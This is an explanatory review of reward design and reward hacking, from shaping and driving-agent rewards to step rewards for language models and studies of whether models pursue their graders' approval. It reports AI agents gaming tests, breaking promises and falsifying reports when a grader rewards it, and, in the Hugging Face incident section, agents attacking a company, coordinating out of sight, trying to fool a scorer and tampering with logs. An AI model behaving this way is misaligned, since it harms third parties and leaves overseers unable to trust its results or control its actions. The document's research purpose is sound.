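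Marklund and colleagues also imagine an AI therapist for people with obsessive-compulsive disorder. Human therapists may ask a patient to resist a compulsion for a minute, then for longer and longer periods. A reward model trained on comparisons of therapists' transcripts might reward the one-minute successes. A cured patient leaves and provides no more reward, so the program could collect the most reward by repeating the first exercise indefinitely. The company could correct this once it noticed, but the program might then repeat some other intermediate step instead.

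The formal result covers only the three-situation task. Marklund and colleagues expect the problem to be more widespread, but their definition requires the learned reward to be an exact mixture of reward and value, which they acknowledge is unlikely in real systems.

### What more data can correct

Leike and colleagues hoped that reward modelling would solve a whole class of safety problems, provided people supplied the right data and the reward model generalised correctly from it. More data can help with chance errors, such as a rater's slip or a situation that appears in too few clips. The Private Eye agent sometimes jumped at the suspect and missed. Marklund and colleagues take this as a sign that the reward model had also failed to distinguish nearly catching him from catching him. More clips of failed jumps might have corrected that.

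However, collecting more comparisons between clips of equal length doesn't help the designer determine the unknown constant. The designer has to collect another kind of comparison, such as one that includes steps after the goal. Once Knox and colleagues included those steps, larger sets of preferences brought the scores closer to where they should be.

In other cases, the algorithm reaches the wrong answer even with unlimited data. Marklund and colleagues analyse a person who judges a clip by the reward in it plus the value of the situation where it ends. Suppose she compares two clips that start in the same garden. The dog takes one step to the doorstep in the first clip and one step behind the shed in the second. Because the start is the same, her choice depends only on how much better it is to be on the doorstep than behind the shed. An algorithm that assumes she is comparing total reward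 will attribute the whole difference to the reward for being in those places.

If she makes enough comparisons of this kind, covering every situation, the learned reward becomes equal to value, apart from a constant. Marklund and colleagues prove this for an infinite set of comparisons. In the example of the dog on the doorstep, the learned reward produces the worst possible behaviour. With longer clips, the algorithm learns a mixture of reward and value.

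The form of the reward model also matters. When two clips start in the same place and chance plays no part, a person who compares regret makes the same choices as the person Marklund and colleagues describe, because the value of the start cancels out. Their algorithm can score only places, so it has to reward being on the doorstep. A model that scored moves could fit the same answers with advantages, which would reward the step onto the doorstep and give nothing for staying there. But these comparisons would leave a separate unknown constant for each starting place, so the model could still learn to reward going around in a loop.

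A designer who thinks people compare regret could shift the learned scores so that the best action in every situation scores 0. Knox and colleagues tried this, and the agent that maximised total score then did as well as the one that chose the best-scoring action. They still advise against it, because if people turn out to compare total reward, the shift can change which behaviour is best. A more sophisticated assumption about people can do harm when it is wrong, as it did in Sumers and colleagues' simulations for the listener that credited a speaker with too much foresight. Adding steps after the goal is safer, because the designer doesn't have to decide whether people compare regret or total reward.

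## Whether intermediate rewards help more than they mislead

Most engineers who reward intermediate steps write a formula for the reward and adjust it by trial and error, rather than asking people for praise. Designers of games, robots and driving agents have done this for decades. More recently, researchers training language models have directly compared rewarding steps with rewarding results.

### Rewards tuned by trial and error

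In 2016, OpenAI trained an agent to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game. Players try to finish the course ahead of the other boats, but the game gives points for hitting targets along the route. OpenAI used those points as the reward. The agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a circle and knock over three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way, yet it scored about 20 per cent more than human players on average. The targets did no harm to players who also wanted to win, but the agent was rewarded only for points.

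Anyone watching the screen can see this fault and change the points. In 2023, Booth, Knox and colleagues examined this trial-and-error method in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*. They used a food-and-water task from Singh and colleagues' experiments, in which the agent has to drink before it can eat. They found that a reward function that worked well with one learning algorithm, or one choice of settings, could work worse with another. When they observed experts designing rewards for the task, the experts also overfitted their rewards to the algorithm they had used for testing.

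The experts also tended to set the reward for each situation by how good they thought it was. Even when the ranking is sensible, this can teach the wrong behavior. An agent rewarded for being hungry but not thirsty may stay hungry beside the water, like the dog that stayed on the doorstep.

### Rewards for self-driving cars

Faults like these are common in published work. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) reviewed 19 papers on training agents to drive. They judged, partly subjectively, that 13 of the papers rewarded agents for how they drove as well as for the results. These agents got more reward for staying near the middle of the lane, steering straight or not changing lanes, although a good driver sometimes changes lanes to keep away from a pedestrian.

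Eight of the ten papers studied closely used shaping. None of the eight separated the bonuses from the reward that defined the task, and none discussed whether the bonuses left the best policy unchanged, even though the 1999 theorem on potential-based shaping gives a way to check. Only two acknowledged using shaping, and one of them reported that its racing cars missed the best line because the reward kept them in the middle of the track.

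Knox and colleagues also compared a car that drives halfway and crashes with a car that stays parked. Of the nine reward functions they could test, seven gave the car that crashed a higher total reward. Suppose a car earns 1 point per kilometre on a 20-kilometre trip and loses 5 points for a crash. Driving halfway and crashing earns 10 − 5 = 5 points, while staying parked earns 0.

A penalty of 50 reverses that order, since the crash now totals −40. But two successful trips make up for it, so the formula still favours driving over parking as long as the car crashes less than once every 50 kilometres. In this formula, the penalty equals the number of kilometres per crash that the designer is willing to accept. None of the nine published functions demanded safer driving than Knox and colleagues' rough estimate for a drunk American aged 16 or 17, and the strictest would have accepted about 2,000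 times as many crashes. (One of the nine came from a racing video game, to which real-world standards don't apply.)

Designers have a reason to keep the penalty for crashing low. An untrained agent crashes constantly, so under a realistic penalty it may learn to stay parked. Knox and colleagues suggest starting with an agent that can already drive fairly well, or raising the penalty gradually to its true value as the agent improves.

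All eight teams that described their design process had adjusted the reward by trial and error. This may be why the review found no driving agent trapped as badly as the boat, since a designer would have noticed the problem and changed the formula. But tuning can remove only the faults that appear with the algorithm, roads and amount of training that the designer tests. The crash penalties remained far too low even in work that experts had tuned and published.

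### Steps and answers in language models

A language model solving a maths problem writes out its reasoning before the answer. Developers can reward the final answer alone, which is an outcome reward, or score every step, which is a process reward. Outcome rewards are close to the rewards from results that Silver and Sutton favour. They take little work to assign when the answer is known, but they also reward a right answer reached by bad reasoning and give no credit to a long solution if only the last line is wrong.

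It can also leave the model with nothing to learn from. In a widely used algorithm called Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, the model writes several answers to each problem, and the algorithm calculates the advantage of answer i as

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − the group's average reward) / the group's standard deviation.

If one answer in a group of eight is right and earns a reward of 1, its advantage is about 2.65, and each wrong answer gets −0.38. If all eight are wrong, every advantage is 0. On a problem that the model solves once in a thousand attempts, about 99 per cent of groups will be all wrong. A reward for good steps could distinguish between those wrong answers.

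Early comparisons gave step rewards some support. In 2022, Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind compared feedback on each step with feedback on final answers alone, using grade-school maths problems. Final-answer feedback produced about as many correct answers and needed fewer labels. But they needed feedback on steps, or a reward model that imitated it, to get correct reasoning. Among solutions with correct answers, their best methods reduced the share with faulty reasoning from the previous best of 14 per cent to 3.4 per cent.

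In 2023, Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI trained a reward model on about 800,000 human labels for individual solution steps, then used it to choose one of many solutions that a language model had written. On harder competition problems, the reward model picked a correct solution 78.2 per cent of the time, compared with 72.4 per cent for a model that scored whole solutions. But the language model writing the solutions was not trained on the reward model's scores, so it had no chance to learn how to exploit them.

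DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, gave up on step rewards for its R1 reasoning model in January 2025. Its researchers wrote that steps in general reasoning are hard to define. They are also hard to judge, because automatic labels may be poor and human labelling doesn't scale. A model that scores steps is vulnerable to reward hacking, and retraining it takes more computing power. The researchers still thought step scores were useful for ranking finished answers or guiding a search. R1's success with simple checks of the final answer made them popular, but it doesn't prove that a better step reward would have failed.

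### Paying for extra steps

How developers combine the step scores also matters. Suppose a reward model estimates the chance that a partial solution will end in a correct answer. It gives 0.5 at the start, 0.8 after the first step and 0.9 after the second. If the model being trained is rewarded with the sum of the scores after each step, it earns 1.7 for this two-step solution. If it then adds four steps that restate the same facts, and the estimate stays at 0.9, it earns 5.3.

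Rewarding the change in the estimate removes this incentive. The two useful steps earn 0.3 and 0.1, and each restatement earns 0. If developers set the last score to the checked result, 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the changes add up to 0.5 or −0.5, however many steps the model writes. The intermediate scores cancel as they do in potential-based shaping, but setting the last score this way adds an extra copy of the outcome reward at the end.

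In *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning* (2024), Gao, Xu and colleagues found that a language model could raise its reward by repeating correct but unnecessary steps. To counter this, they capped the step scores and rewarded the differences between neighbouring ones. In *Rewarding Progress*, from the same year, Setlur and colleagues scored each step by how much it changed another model's chance of finishing correctly. They reported that training with these scores was five to six times as sample-efficient as training with scores for whole answers, and improved accuracy by more than 6 per cent. These results suggest that how step rewards are designed can matter as much as whether they are used.

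Giving intermediate rewards in the right form doesn't correct a scorer that is wrong about the steps. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of errors in automatic rewards for language models. In one, researchers trained a model against a step scorer, and 43 per cent of the gain in reward disappeared when they rephrased the model's solutions. This suggests that the model had partly learned to write in a style the scorer rated highly. In another, developers used a step scorer to reward whole solutions, and a small model's accuracy on grade-school maths fell from 71 to 31 per cent. Scorers also become less accurate during training if nobody updates them, because the model starts writing solutions unlike those the scorers learned from.

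### Errors in checking the result

Checks of final answers can also fail. Some programs reject "0.5" when the answer sheet has "1/2". Gupta and Joshi report that four configurations of common maths checkers accepted from 54 to 95 per cent of rewritten answers that were mathematically equivalent to the reference. In 28.5 per cent of sampled programming problems, an attacker that kept trying found a patch that passed the tests but was known to be wrong.

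Whether such errors spoil training depends on whether the model can learn to cause them. Let ρ⁺ be the chance that the checker accepts a wrong answer and ρ⁻ the chance that it rejects a right one. If these chances don't depend on anything else about the answer, the average reward is 1 − ρ⁻ for a right answer and ρ⁺ for a wrong one, so the difference between them is

J = 1 − ρ⁺ − ρ⁻.

If the checker reverses 40 per cent of its verdicts at random, J is only 0.2, but right answers still earn more on average. When the rewards were reversed for 40 per cent of the questions, one of Alibaba's Qwen models improved from 4.8 to 72 per cent on a maths test, compared with 75.9 per cent when the rewards were correct. But one of Meta's Llama models collapsed when 30 per cent of the rewards were wrong.

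An error that the model can trigger does far more damage. When researchers made a checker accept any answer containing the word "python", accuracy on simple arithmetic tasks ended at 0.6 per cent, compared with 85.6 per cent under a correct checker. *The Dark Side of Rich Rewards (2024)*, a study of agents rewarded by models that interpret images and text, also found that rewards given wrongly did more harm than rewards wrongly withheld. Step rewards give a model more opportunities to find such an error, because every step is scored instead of only the answer.

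### Gains from random rewards

A model's improvement during training doesn't show that it learned anything from the reward. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, trained models with GRPO on maths problems and replaced the correct reward with worse ones. One gave each answer 1 or 0 by a coin toss, another rewarded only certain wrong answers, and a third rewarded any answer inside a box, right or wrong. The table gives the results for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which scored 49.4 per cent on a standard test of 500 problems before training.

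| Reward | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Correct answers | 29.1 |
| Most common answer among the model's own attempts | 27.1 |
| Selected wrong answers | 24.1 |
| Coin toss | 21.4 |
| Any answer in a box | 13.8 |

The general-purpose Qwen2.5 models also improved when rewarded for wrong answers, but less reliably when rewarded at random. Llama 3 models and OLMo 2, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, usually gained little from either kind of reward, and some got worse. Even for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, rewarding correct answers clearly worked better on problems from a 2025 competition, written after the model's training data ended.

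Shao and colleagues traced much of the gain to the model's existing tendency to write Python code in its solutions. Before this training, it did so in 65 per cent of them, although it could not run the code, and those solutions were correct much more often than the others. Training raised the share above 90 per cent, even with random rewards. Making the model begin with a sentence about using Python was alone enough to raise its score by 15 points. The same sentence lowered a Llama model's score by nearly 22 points, because Llama had no such useful tendency.

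Rewards assigned by coin toss can strengthen a habit, even though GRPO's rewards and penalties should cancel out on average. Shao and colleagues offered clipping as a hypothesis in 2025 and presented it as the explanation in their February 2026 revision. Clipping limits how far an update can push a word's probability. If the limit is a fifth of the current probability, a word with a probability of 0.02 can rise only to 0.024 before the algorithm stops pushing it up. A word with a probability of 0.9 has an upper limit above 1, which it can never reach, so clipping can only limit its falls. Over many random updates, this favours what the model already tends to write. When the researchers switched clipping off, the model no longer reliably improved, though individual runs still got better or worse by chance.

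Others dispute this explanation. *Exploration vs Exploitation (2025)* argues that clipping under random rewards mainly changes how varied the model's answers are. Gupta and Joshi describe evidence that Qwen had been trained on the test problems. Given the first 60 per cent of each problem, it could reproduce the rest for more than half of them, compared with about 4 per cent for Llama. On problems it had not been trained on, only correct rewards gave stable gains. Gupta and Joshi also cite work that attributes the effect to the strength of the starting model, and consider the question open.

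*Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) found gains on newly generated arithmetic problems, so leaked test questions can't be the whole cause. The study used two versions of OLMo 2, one from the end of its general training and one from slightly later, after training on more selective material had begun. Both then learned from the same answers with the same random rewards. When the later version had written the answers, it gained 13.7 points on average, while the earlier version gained 2.9. The results varied widely between runs, but the difference must come partly from the models, because the answers and rewards were identical.

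In a further test, they replaced the maths questions with random text. A later version of OLMo rose from 20.5 per cent to 68.5 per cent in its best run when they kept the instruction to solve a maths problem, but never exceeded 23 per cent without it. Random rewards can apparently bring out an ability that the model has but rarely uses. Researchers who test a step reward on such a model could therefore credit it with an improvement that random rewards could also produce. Gupta and Joshi found that 44 of the 46 studies in their review that trained a model used Qwen. They recommend that researchers also report results with random rewards and with other families of models.

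### Advice that conflicts with shaping

Combining two kinds of help can also work worse than using either alone. In *Human-Allied Relational Reinforcement Learning*, Golivand, Shindo and colleagues (2025) tested advice in a simplified version of the Atari game Kangaroo, where a mother kangaroo climbs ladders to reach her baby. They had GPT-5 write rules for good play and counted how many the trained agent followed.

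| Help given to the agent | No enemies | With a monkey |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3 of 3 rules | 1 of 4 |
| Shaping rewards | 3 of 3 | 1 of 4 |
| Advice before training | 3 of 3 | 1 of 4 |
| Shaping and advice before training | 2 of 3 | 1 of 4 |
| Advice when the agent is unsure | not tested | 3 of 4 |
| The same advice, with the reason for it | not tested | 4 of 4 |

The agent was advised to go up when on a ladder, which seemed harmless. The algorithm applied this advice by raising its estimate of the value of going up above its estimate for any other action. The agent then began climbing down so that it could climb up again. Wiewiora's starting guesses for potential-based shaping don't cause this, because experience corrects them. Here the algorithm could raise the estimate again whenever the agent followed the advice, regardless of what the agent had experienced.

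This is a small result. The score fell by only one rule out of three, the table gives no spread across repeated runs, and a language model chose the rules. The rules may also miss some bad behaviour, since advice alone also has a perfect score even though the researchers describe the ladder loop in a version without extensive shaping. Still, the experiment shows why advice that seems correct can make an agent worse, particularly when the agent could already learn the task without help.

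### When step rewards have helped

Step scores have the best record when developers use them to choose among finished answers. They can also help in training when results alone give no information. In one study that Gupta and Joshi describe, researchers consulted a step scorer only when every attempt at a problem had failed. This avoided the reward hacking that occurred when the scorer supplied the whole reward. It also limits the step reward to cases where success is too rare to learn from, which is the problem that first led designers to use shaping.

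Rewards that measure progress are safer than rewards for being in a good position or for taking another step. The classical theorem assumes a fixed score for each situation, so designers who keep changing the bonuses need more than that theorem. In an August 2026 survey of shaping that changes during training, Bahrpeyma compares twelve families of methods and finds that whether a guarantee still holds also depends on the rest of the training system. For example, an agent may relearn from stored experience whose rewards are out of date. Researchers have not yet resolved how quickly the bonuses can change without making learning unstable.

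Designers also need both a measure of success separate from the step reward and a comparison of the agent before and after training, because people often don't notice when their feedback has failed. In *Assessing Policy Updates* (Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat, 2025), volunteers corrected an agent in a grid and judged whether the updated agent was better. They tended to assume their feedback had helped, even after being told it might not. They detected failures more reliably when they saw the old and new agents side by side in a setting where the two differed most.

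Most of this evidence comes from small games, maths and short programming tasks. For agents that use tools over many steps, Gupta and Joshi found audits of the programs that grade them but no studies of how grading errors affect training. Final success is rarest and step rewards are most tempting in these longer tasks, and a wrongly rewarded step may be harder to notice there than a boat going in circles.

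## Whether trained agents come to pursue the reward itself

The boat that circled a lagoon in CoastRunners behaved as though it wanted points. It could have behaved the same way without representing points, if training had only given it a habit of turning at a certain spot. The difference matters once an agent can seize the source of its reward. The formal results on agents that do this assume that they choose their actions to get reward. In 2022, Alex Turner argued that training doesn't generally produce such agents.

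### What the reward does to the policy

Turner's argument is mainly about policy-gradient algorithms, the family that includes GRPO. The simplest of them is REINFORCE. When the agent takes action a in situation s and goes on to collect a return G, the algorithm changes the policy's parameters θ by

Δθ = α × G × ∇ log π(a | s).

This is COACH's rule with the return in place of the teacher's feedback and ∇π/π written as ∇ log π. As before, α sets the step size.

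Suppose a cleaning robot can either bin a piece of rubbish or leave it, and the probability that it bins it is 1/(1 + e^−θ), where θ is its only parameter. When θ is 0, the probability is 50 per cent and ∇ log π for binning is 0.5. The robot bins the rubbish, and its owner presses a button that gives a reward of 1. If α is 1, θ rises by 0.5 and the probability rises to 62 per cent. A reward of 2 would have raised it to 73 per cent.

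The policy never receives the reward as an input. The algorithm uses the reward only to scale a change in θ. If the owner unplugged the button after training, the robot would keep binning rubbish just as often. The update rule doesn't require the robot to have any representation of the button.

In a large network, the update strengthens whatever computation led to the act. For the robot, this might include recognising a crisp packet, steering towards it and finding the bin. Turner therefore expects such a robot to end up valuing something like rubbish in bins. If it later learns what the button does, and it cares about the floor, it has a reason not to press the button. Pressing it would train the robot to press it again, and a robot that spends its days at the button leaves the floor dirty.

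Turner argues that selecting for high reward doesn't necessarily produce agents that want reward, because training selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies reward. If the robot trained only in a blue room, every reward came with blue walls, but few people would predict that it would come to want blue walls. Evolution likewise selected for the spread of genes but produced people who mostly want other things.

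Theorems that guarantee an agent will learn the best policy don't support the reply either, because they assume that the agent tries every action. A robot that has never pressed the button has had no training in pressing it. Turner advises keeping the button out of reach until the robot can foresee what pressing it would do.

Turner also concludes, more broadly, that designers should ask what each reward will strengthen, whereas they usually write a reward as a statement of how good each outcome is and then worry about what a perfect maximiser would do with it. An owner who presses the button whenever the floor looks clean strengthens sweeping rubbish under the rug as well as sweeping it up, even if she doesn't want it under the rug. She might do better to press it only when she has watched the rubbish go into the bin.

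This advice is good but hard to follow. Rewarding an honest answer might strengthen the agent's honesty or its tendency to guess what the examiner wants to hear. Turner admits he has relatively little idea how to improve a reward function so that it produces better thinking in the agent.

### Agents that carry an estimate of reward

Some agents represent reward, as TAMER does by predicting its trainer's feedback. A planning agent may simulate several futures and score each with an estimate learned from past rewards. Turner accepts that AIXI, the theoretical ideal learner, would pursue its reward signal, but he doubts that engineers will train anything like it. He suspects that whether other planning agents pursue reward depends on how much of each decision comes from searching through options at the time.

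Even a planner pursues only what its estimate rates highly. Suppose the robot's estimate comes entirely from days when it binned rubbish and a light on the button flashed. That training might produce an estimate that scores clean floors or one that scores the flashing light, since both fit it equally well. When the robot first imagines pressing the button in a dirty room, the first estimate gives the plan 0 and the second gives it 1. The mathematics of planning doesn't determine which estimate training will produce.

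### Selection where the reward is wrong

The most serious objection concerns cases in which the reward does not match the task. In the discussion of Turner's essay, one researcher argued that a system with a sophisticated understanding of the world will usually score better by choosing what it expects to earn reward than by trying to complete the task, so gradient descent should come to favour choosing for reward. The two approaches would score equally only if the reward matched the task perfectly in practice, which he thought was an extremely strong condition.

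Suppose a language model begins 10 per cent of its attempts by working out what the grader, the program or model that scores its answers, will check. In the other 90 per cent, it just tries to solve the problem. If the check is sound and both kinds of attempt succeed, both earn 1, so neither has an advantage. If the check is faulty, perhaps only the attempts that considered the grader earn 1. Subtracting the average reward of 0.1 then gives those attempts an advantage of 0.9 and the others −0.1, before GRPO's scaling. Even if only one check in twenty is faulty, that one creates all the pressure between the two ways of thinking, and it favours thinking about the grader.

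The same example shows what Turner's view depends on. If the model never thinks about the grader, training has no such thoughts to strengthen. If one simple trick passes every faulty check, the model can learn just that trick and still pass. A general strategy of working out what the grader will reward becomes more useful when the faults vary from task to task. Turner noted in 2022 that a broad curriculum might strengthen thoughts about reward, since they would help on every task, while skill at mazes or sonnets helps only with those tasks.

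How often a model thinks about reward before reinforcement learning begins therefore matters a great deal, and Turner has changed his mind about it. In 2022 he imagined an agent that knew nothing about reward when training began, much as a child grows attached to friends long before learning about the brain. But language models are first trained on text that discusses reinforcement learning, exam marking and software tests. Turner now says he hadn't appreciated this, and that rewarding the models could strengthen their existing thoughts about reward. He adds that the text also includes claims that clever AIs always chase reward, and that models may imitate the AIs it describes.

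Another reply is that the researchers who build learning algorithms want reward to rise, whatever the agent pursues. If an algorithm produces agents that overlook available reward, these researchers change the algorithm, the network or the data and try again. An agent from an ordinary maze experiment may therefore be weak evidence about agents trained with a method that a team has refined for years to get the highest scores.

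This gives us less reason to be reassured by the flaws in present algorithms. It doesn't show what the resulting agents pursue, because an agent that cares about clean floors rather than reward can also score highly when the checks are good. Researchers also discard agents they catch cheating, which selects both for agents that earn reward honestly and for agents whose cheating goes unnoticed.

### Pursuit or habit

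A model that cheats on a test may only be repeating something that once earned reward. For instance, it may have learned to mark difficult software tests to be skipped. To show that the model pursues the reward itself, researchers need evidence that its behaviour would change if its beliefs about the reward changed.

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), who work at OpenAI and the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, define a model as reward-seeking to the degree that it represents its grader and bases its behaviour on what it believes the grader rewards. The circling boat doesn't meet this definition. The definition covers both a model that values the grader's approval for its own sake and one that seeks approval for another purpose, such as avoiding further training. It also covers graders outside training, including programs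 that monitor a model in use.

Turner's standard is stricter than Højmark and colleagues' definition. He calls an agent a reward optimiser only if it reliably prefers reward to completing the task when it can have only one. A model could meet their definition but not his, for example by doing what the grader rewards only when the task leaves room for choice.

### Changing what a model believes about its grader

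The obvious test is to tell a model what earns a high score and see whether it does it. Models sometimes do, even when the user directly asks for something else. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, by Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), gives an example from a late stage in the training of o3, an OpenAI reasoning model. The user asked for a random odd number, but a stray block of text described a grader that rewarded even ones, and the model answered 4.

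Such examples are hard to turn into a measurement because a capable model may recognise the conflict as a test. In some transcripts, the model reasoned that it should side with the user because graders would reward that. Højmark and colleagues found that stating the grader's wishes in the prompt could reveal reward-seeking, but couldn't reliably show whether one version of a model was more reward-seeking than another.

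They therefore changed the models' beliefs beforehand. They had a language model write thousands of articles, memos and transcripts from a fictional world in which, say, OpenAI's grader gives higher marks to code with double quotation marks. These documents described what the grader rewards but never showed an AI acting on it. After training the models on them, they gave the models ordinary programming tasks that didn't mention what the grader rewards.

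One set of beliefs isn't enough, since a model that learns of the grader's taste may assume that users share it. In a preliminary experiment, researchers had trained a model to please OpenAI's leadership and then gave it documents saying that European law required a certain style of code. It concluded that the leadership must support the law and adopted the style. So the documents in the main experiment set the grader against somebody else. One copy of the model learned that the grader wanted double quotation marks and users wanted single ones, and another copy learned the reverse. The measure is

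gap = rate of double quotes when the grader wants them − rate of double quotes when users want them.

A model that ignores both has a gap near 0, and one that always sides with the grader has a gap of 100 percentage points.

To validate the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three models, one to please the grader, one to please the users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the method correctly identified which authority each model was trained to please. On three other kinds of task, the model trained to please users still leaned slightly towards the grader. The researchers attribute this to that model's training, but the result is a reason to trust changes in the gap between versions of a model more than the gap's exact size.

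They then compared four stages of one o3 training run, before any safety training. On average across 14 coding tests, the model's tendency to side with the grader rose during the run, whether the conflict was with users, leadership or European law. Its preferences among those three changed much less. The rise was clear on two of the four main tests, and results on the other two were mixed.

### Promises and test scores

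Højmark and colleagues repeated the experiment with honesty, because quotation marks have no moral importance. The model had to promise a supervisor never to use a certain tool, but could finish its programming task only by using it. One set of documents said the grader rewarded finishing the task by any means, while OpenAI's leadership demanded honesty. The other set reversed these preferences.

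| Stage of training | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded finishing | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

Believing that the grader rewarded finishing roughly doubled the model's odds of breaking a promise at the early stage and multiplied them by nearly 70 at the late stage. A second test, in which the model could succeed only by falsifying a report to regulators, showed the same pattern.

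In both conditions, the late model mostly did what it thought the grader wanted and the leadership didn't. A habit of finishing tasks can't explain this, because the model usually left the task unfinished when it believed that the grader rewarded honesty. A settled commitment to honesty can't explain it either.

The experiment also helps show whether a model has learned a single trick or a broader motive. Redwood Research, another safety organisation, had trained two models on programming tasks until they learned to cheat by changing the tests. If they had learned only that trick, a belief about the grader's preferred coding style should have had little effect on how they wrote code. But the model based on OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b shifted its style towards the grader's preference by 86 percentage points on average, compared with 33 before the training. For the model based on Kimi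 K2.5, the shift rose from 2 points to 15. Redwood had independently judged that the Kimi model had absorbed the training less deeply.

Højmark and colleagues also cite signs of similar behaviour in Anthropic's models. In about 5 per cent of sampled training episodes, a monitor of Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity detected awareness of a grader, even though neither the prompt nor the model's written reasoning mentioned one. For Claude Fable 5, weakening the internal representation of the grader changed the model's behaviour and lowered its reward during training. The model apparently represented its grader, and this helped it score, although, as Turner says, an agent can learn from reward without such a representation.

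These results are limited because the rise during training comes from a single run, mostly on short programming tasks, and because training on fictional documents might change a model in other ways. The models also recalled the grader's wishes far more often than anyone else's. A reader commenting on *Measuring reward seeking via contrastive belief updates* (2026), a LessWrong post about the experiment, suggested that a programming exercise may simply evoke text about exams and marking from the model's training data. That could explain where the thoughts come from, but it doesn't explain as well why their influence grew as training continued, unless training was strengthening them.

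The checkpoints also do not show how the finished product behaves. *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward*, a related paper, used a simple setting to vary what a model knew about its scoring. The released version of o3 scored lower in that setting than two checkpoints from its training. In the discussion of the paper, a reader suggested that safety training between the checkpoints and the release was probably the reason. The reader also quoted an earlier report that further capability training increased reasoning about reward even in models that had already had safety training.

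### Cheating outside the laboratory

METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, found related behaviour in ordinary evaluations. In June 2026, it reported that it had caught OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheating more often than any other public model it had tested with the same standard software (METR, 2026). METR defines cheating as exploiting faults in the test or using strategies that the task forbids.

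The cheating was common enough to spoil the main measurement, the length of task, in skilled human working time, that a model completes in half of its attempts. METR's estimate was about 11 hours if it counted cheating as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted cheating as success.

A high rate of cheating doesn't show why a model cheats. GPT-5.6 Sol might have been pursuing the score, or it might have been using methods that had earned reward on similar tasks. METR also thinks the wording of the instructions affects how often models cheat, which is consistent with both explanations.

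An incident in July 2026 is harder to explain as habit. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of hacking skill. The attack lasted several days, and the agents coordinated it on a shared message board that nobody had authorised. Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, wrote in a summary of the same title that the agents had a general way to cheat within four hours, then spent days trying to trick the scorer into accepting it and tried to tamper with logs.

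Agents that worked for days on fooling a scorer were planning around how their work would be scored, not just repeating an old habit. But the test's score was not necessarily a reward in the technical sense, since an evaluation can produce a score without changing the model. The agents may have wanted to pass the test, and training may have taught them that passing means satisfying the scorer.

### Does reward hacking refute Turner?

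Many people asked Turner whether results like these had proved him wrong. He answers that "reward hacking" covers two things. In one, a system finds an unintended way to satisfy the specification, such as writing the expected answers into a program. In the other, it tries to increase the reward signal for its own sake. Turner had argued only against expecting the second, and he thinks nearly everything researchers have observed is the first.

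He made a similar point about OpenAI's work on models that cheat at programming. The researchers had compared the problem to what happened in Hanoi in 1902, when the government paid for rat tails and people began farming rats. Writing as TurnTrout, he objected that the farmers already wanted money, whereas an AI doesn't start out wanting reward. When someone asked whether the results showed a model optimising for reward, he replied, "Kinda, but not in the way I'm talking about".

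His distinction is sound, though limited. The boat and the model that skips tests both behave as his theory predicts. He also points to a 2024 Anthropic experiment in which researchers trained Claude on a series of increasingly exploitable tasks and then gave it the chance to alter its own reward function. It did so in well under 1 per cent of about 33,000 trials.

But a model that rarely tampers may still pursue reward. Turner acknowledges that an agent could do so by choosing whatever actions earn it, and that researchers had no reliable test for this at the time. The experiment with contrasting beliefs is an attempt at one, and its results don't fit comfortably into either of his categories. A model that changes its quotation marks to suit a grader has done more than find a loophole, but it hasn't tried to increase a signal for its own sake.

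Turner has since stated what evidence would count against his view. In many kinds of task, a model would have to choose getting the reward without doing the task over doing the task without getting the reward more than 70 per cent of the time. This preference would have to come from ordinary reinforcement learning, and the model would also have to try to influence the reward signal or deceive whatever assigns it.

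The late o3 checkpoint partly meets the first condition. When it believed the grader rewarded honesty, it gave up the task about nine times in ten. But keeping a promise is also decent behaviour, and the experiment gave the model no way to influence the signal. The agents in the Hugging Face incident did try to deceive a scorer, but nobody offered them a choice between completing their task without credit and getting credit without completing it.

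Turner's narrow claim therefore holds, but it is much less reassuring in practice than people might think. Knowing that a model doesn't value the number itself does little to help a developer predict whether it will lie when it expects the grader to approve. The distinction matters more for predicting whether a model would take over the source of its reward, since a model that wants to satisfy a grader might have no interest in a high score the grader never gave. Turner now considers direct pursuit of reward more likely than he did in 2022, though he still predicts that it won't arise spontaneously.

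### An experiment to separate the views

A better test would control how the model was trained as well as what it believes. Researchers could start with two versions of a language model, one trained on ordinary text and one on text with discussions of AI training and reward removed. They would then train one copy of each version with checks that always matched the task, and another with checks that were wrong in varied ways one time in twenty. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) describes teaching models to produce a chosen line 20 per cent of the time before rewarding them for it. To refine the test, researchers could similarly set how often a model thinks about its grader at the start.

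After training, the researchers would use documents to change the models' beliefs and give them choices on unfamiliar tasks. In the table, "wants" means only that a model reliably makes the choice.

| Choice | Has learned a habit | Wants the work done | Wants the grader's approval | Wants the reward signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The grader's taste changes, but the user's doesn't | No change | Follows the user | Follows the grader | Follows the grader |
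| Finished work marked as failed, or unfinished work marked as passed | Repeats its routine | Finishes the work | Takes the pass | Takes the pass |
| Approval with no reward recorded, or a recorded reward without approval | Repeats its routine | No preference | Takes the approval | Takes the recorded reward |

The prompts in *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) suggest a further control. In one, a supposed grader tells the model that he gives low scores to cautious answers. Other versions change his name, rephrase the message, or add that he is off duty and isn't scoring the conversation. A model that had learned to react to particular words should respond less to the rephrased message, while one pursuing a high score should respond less to the off-duty grader.

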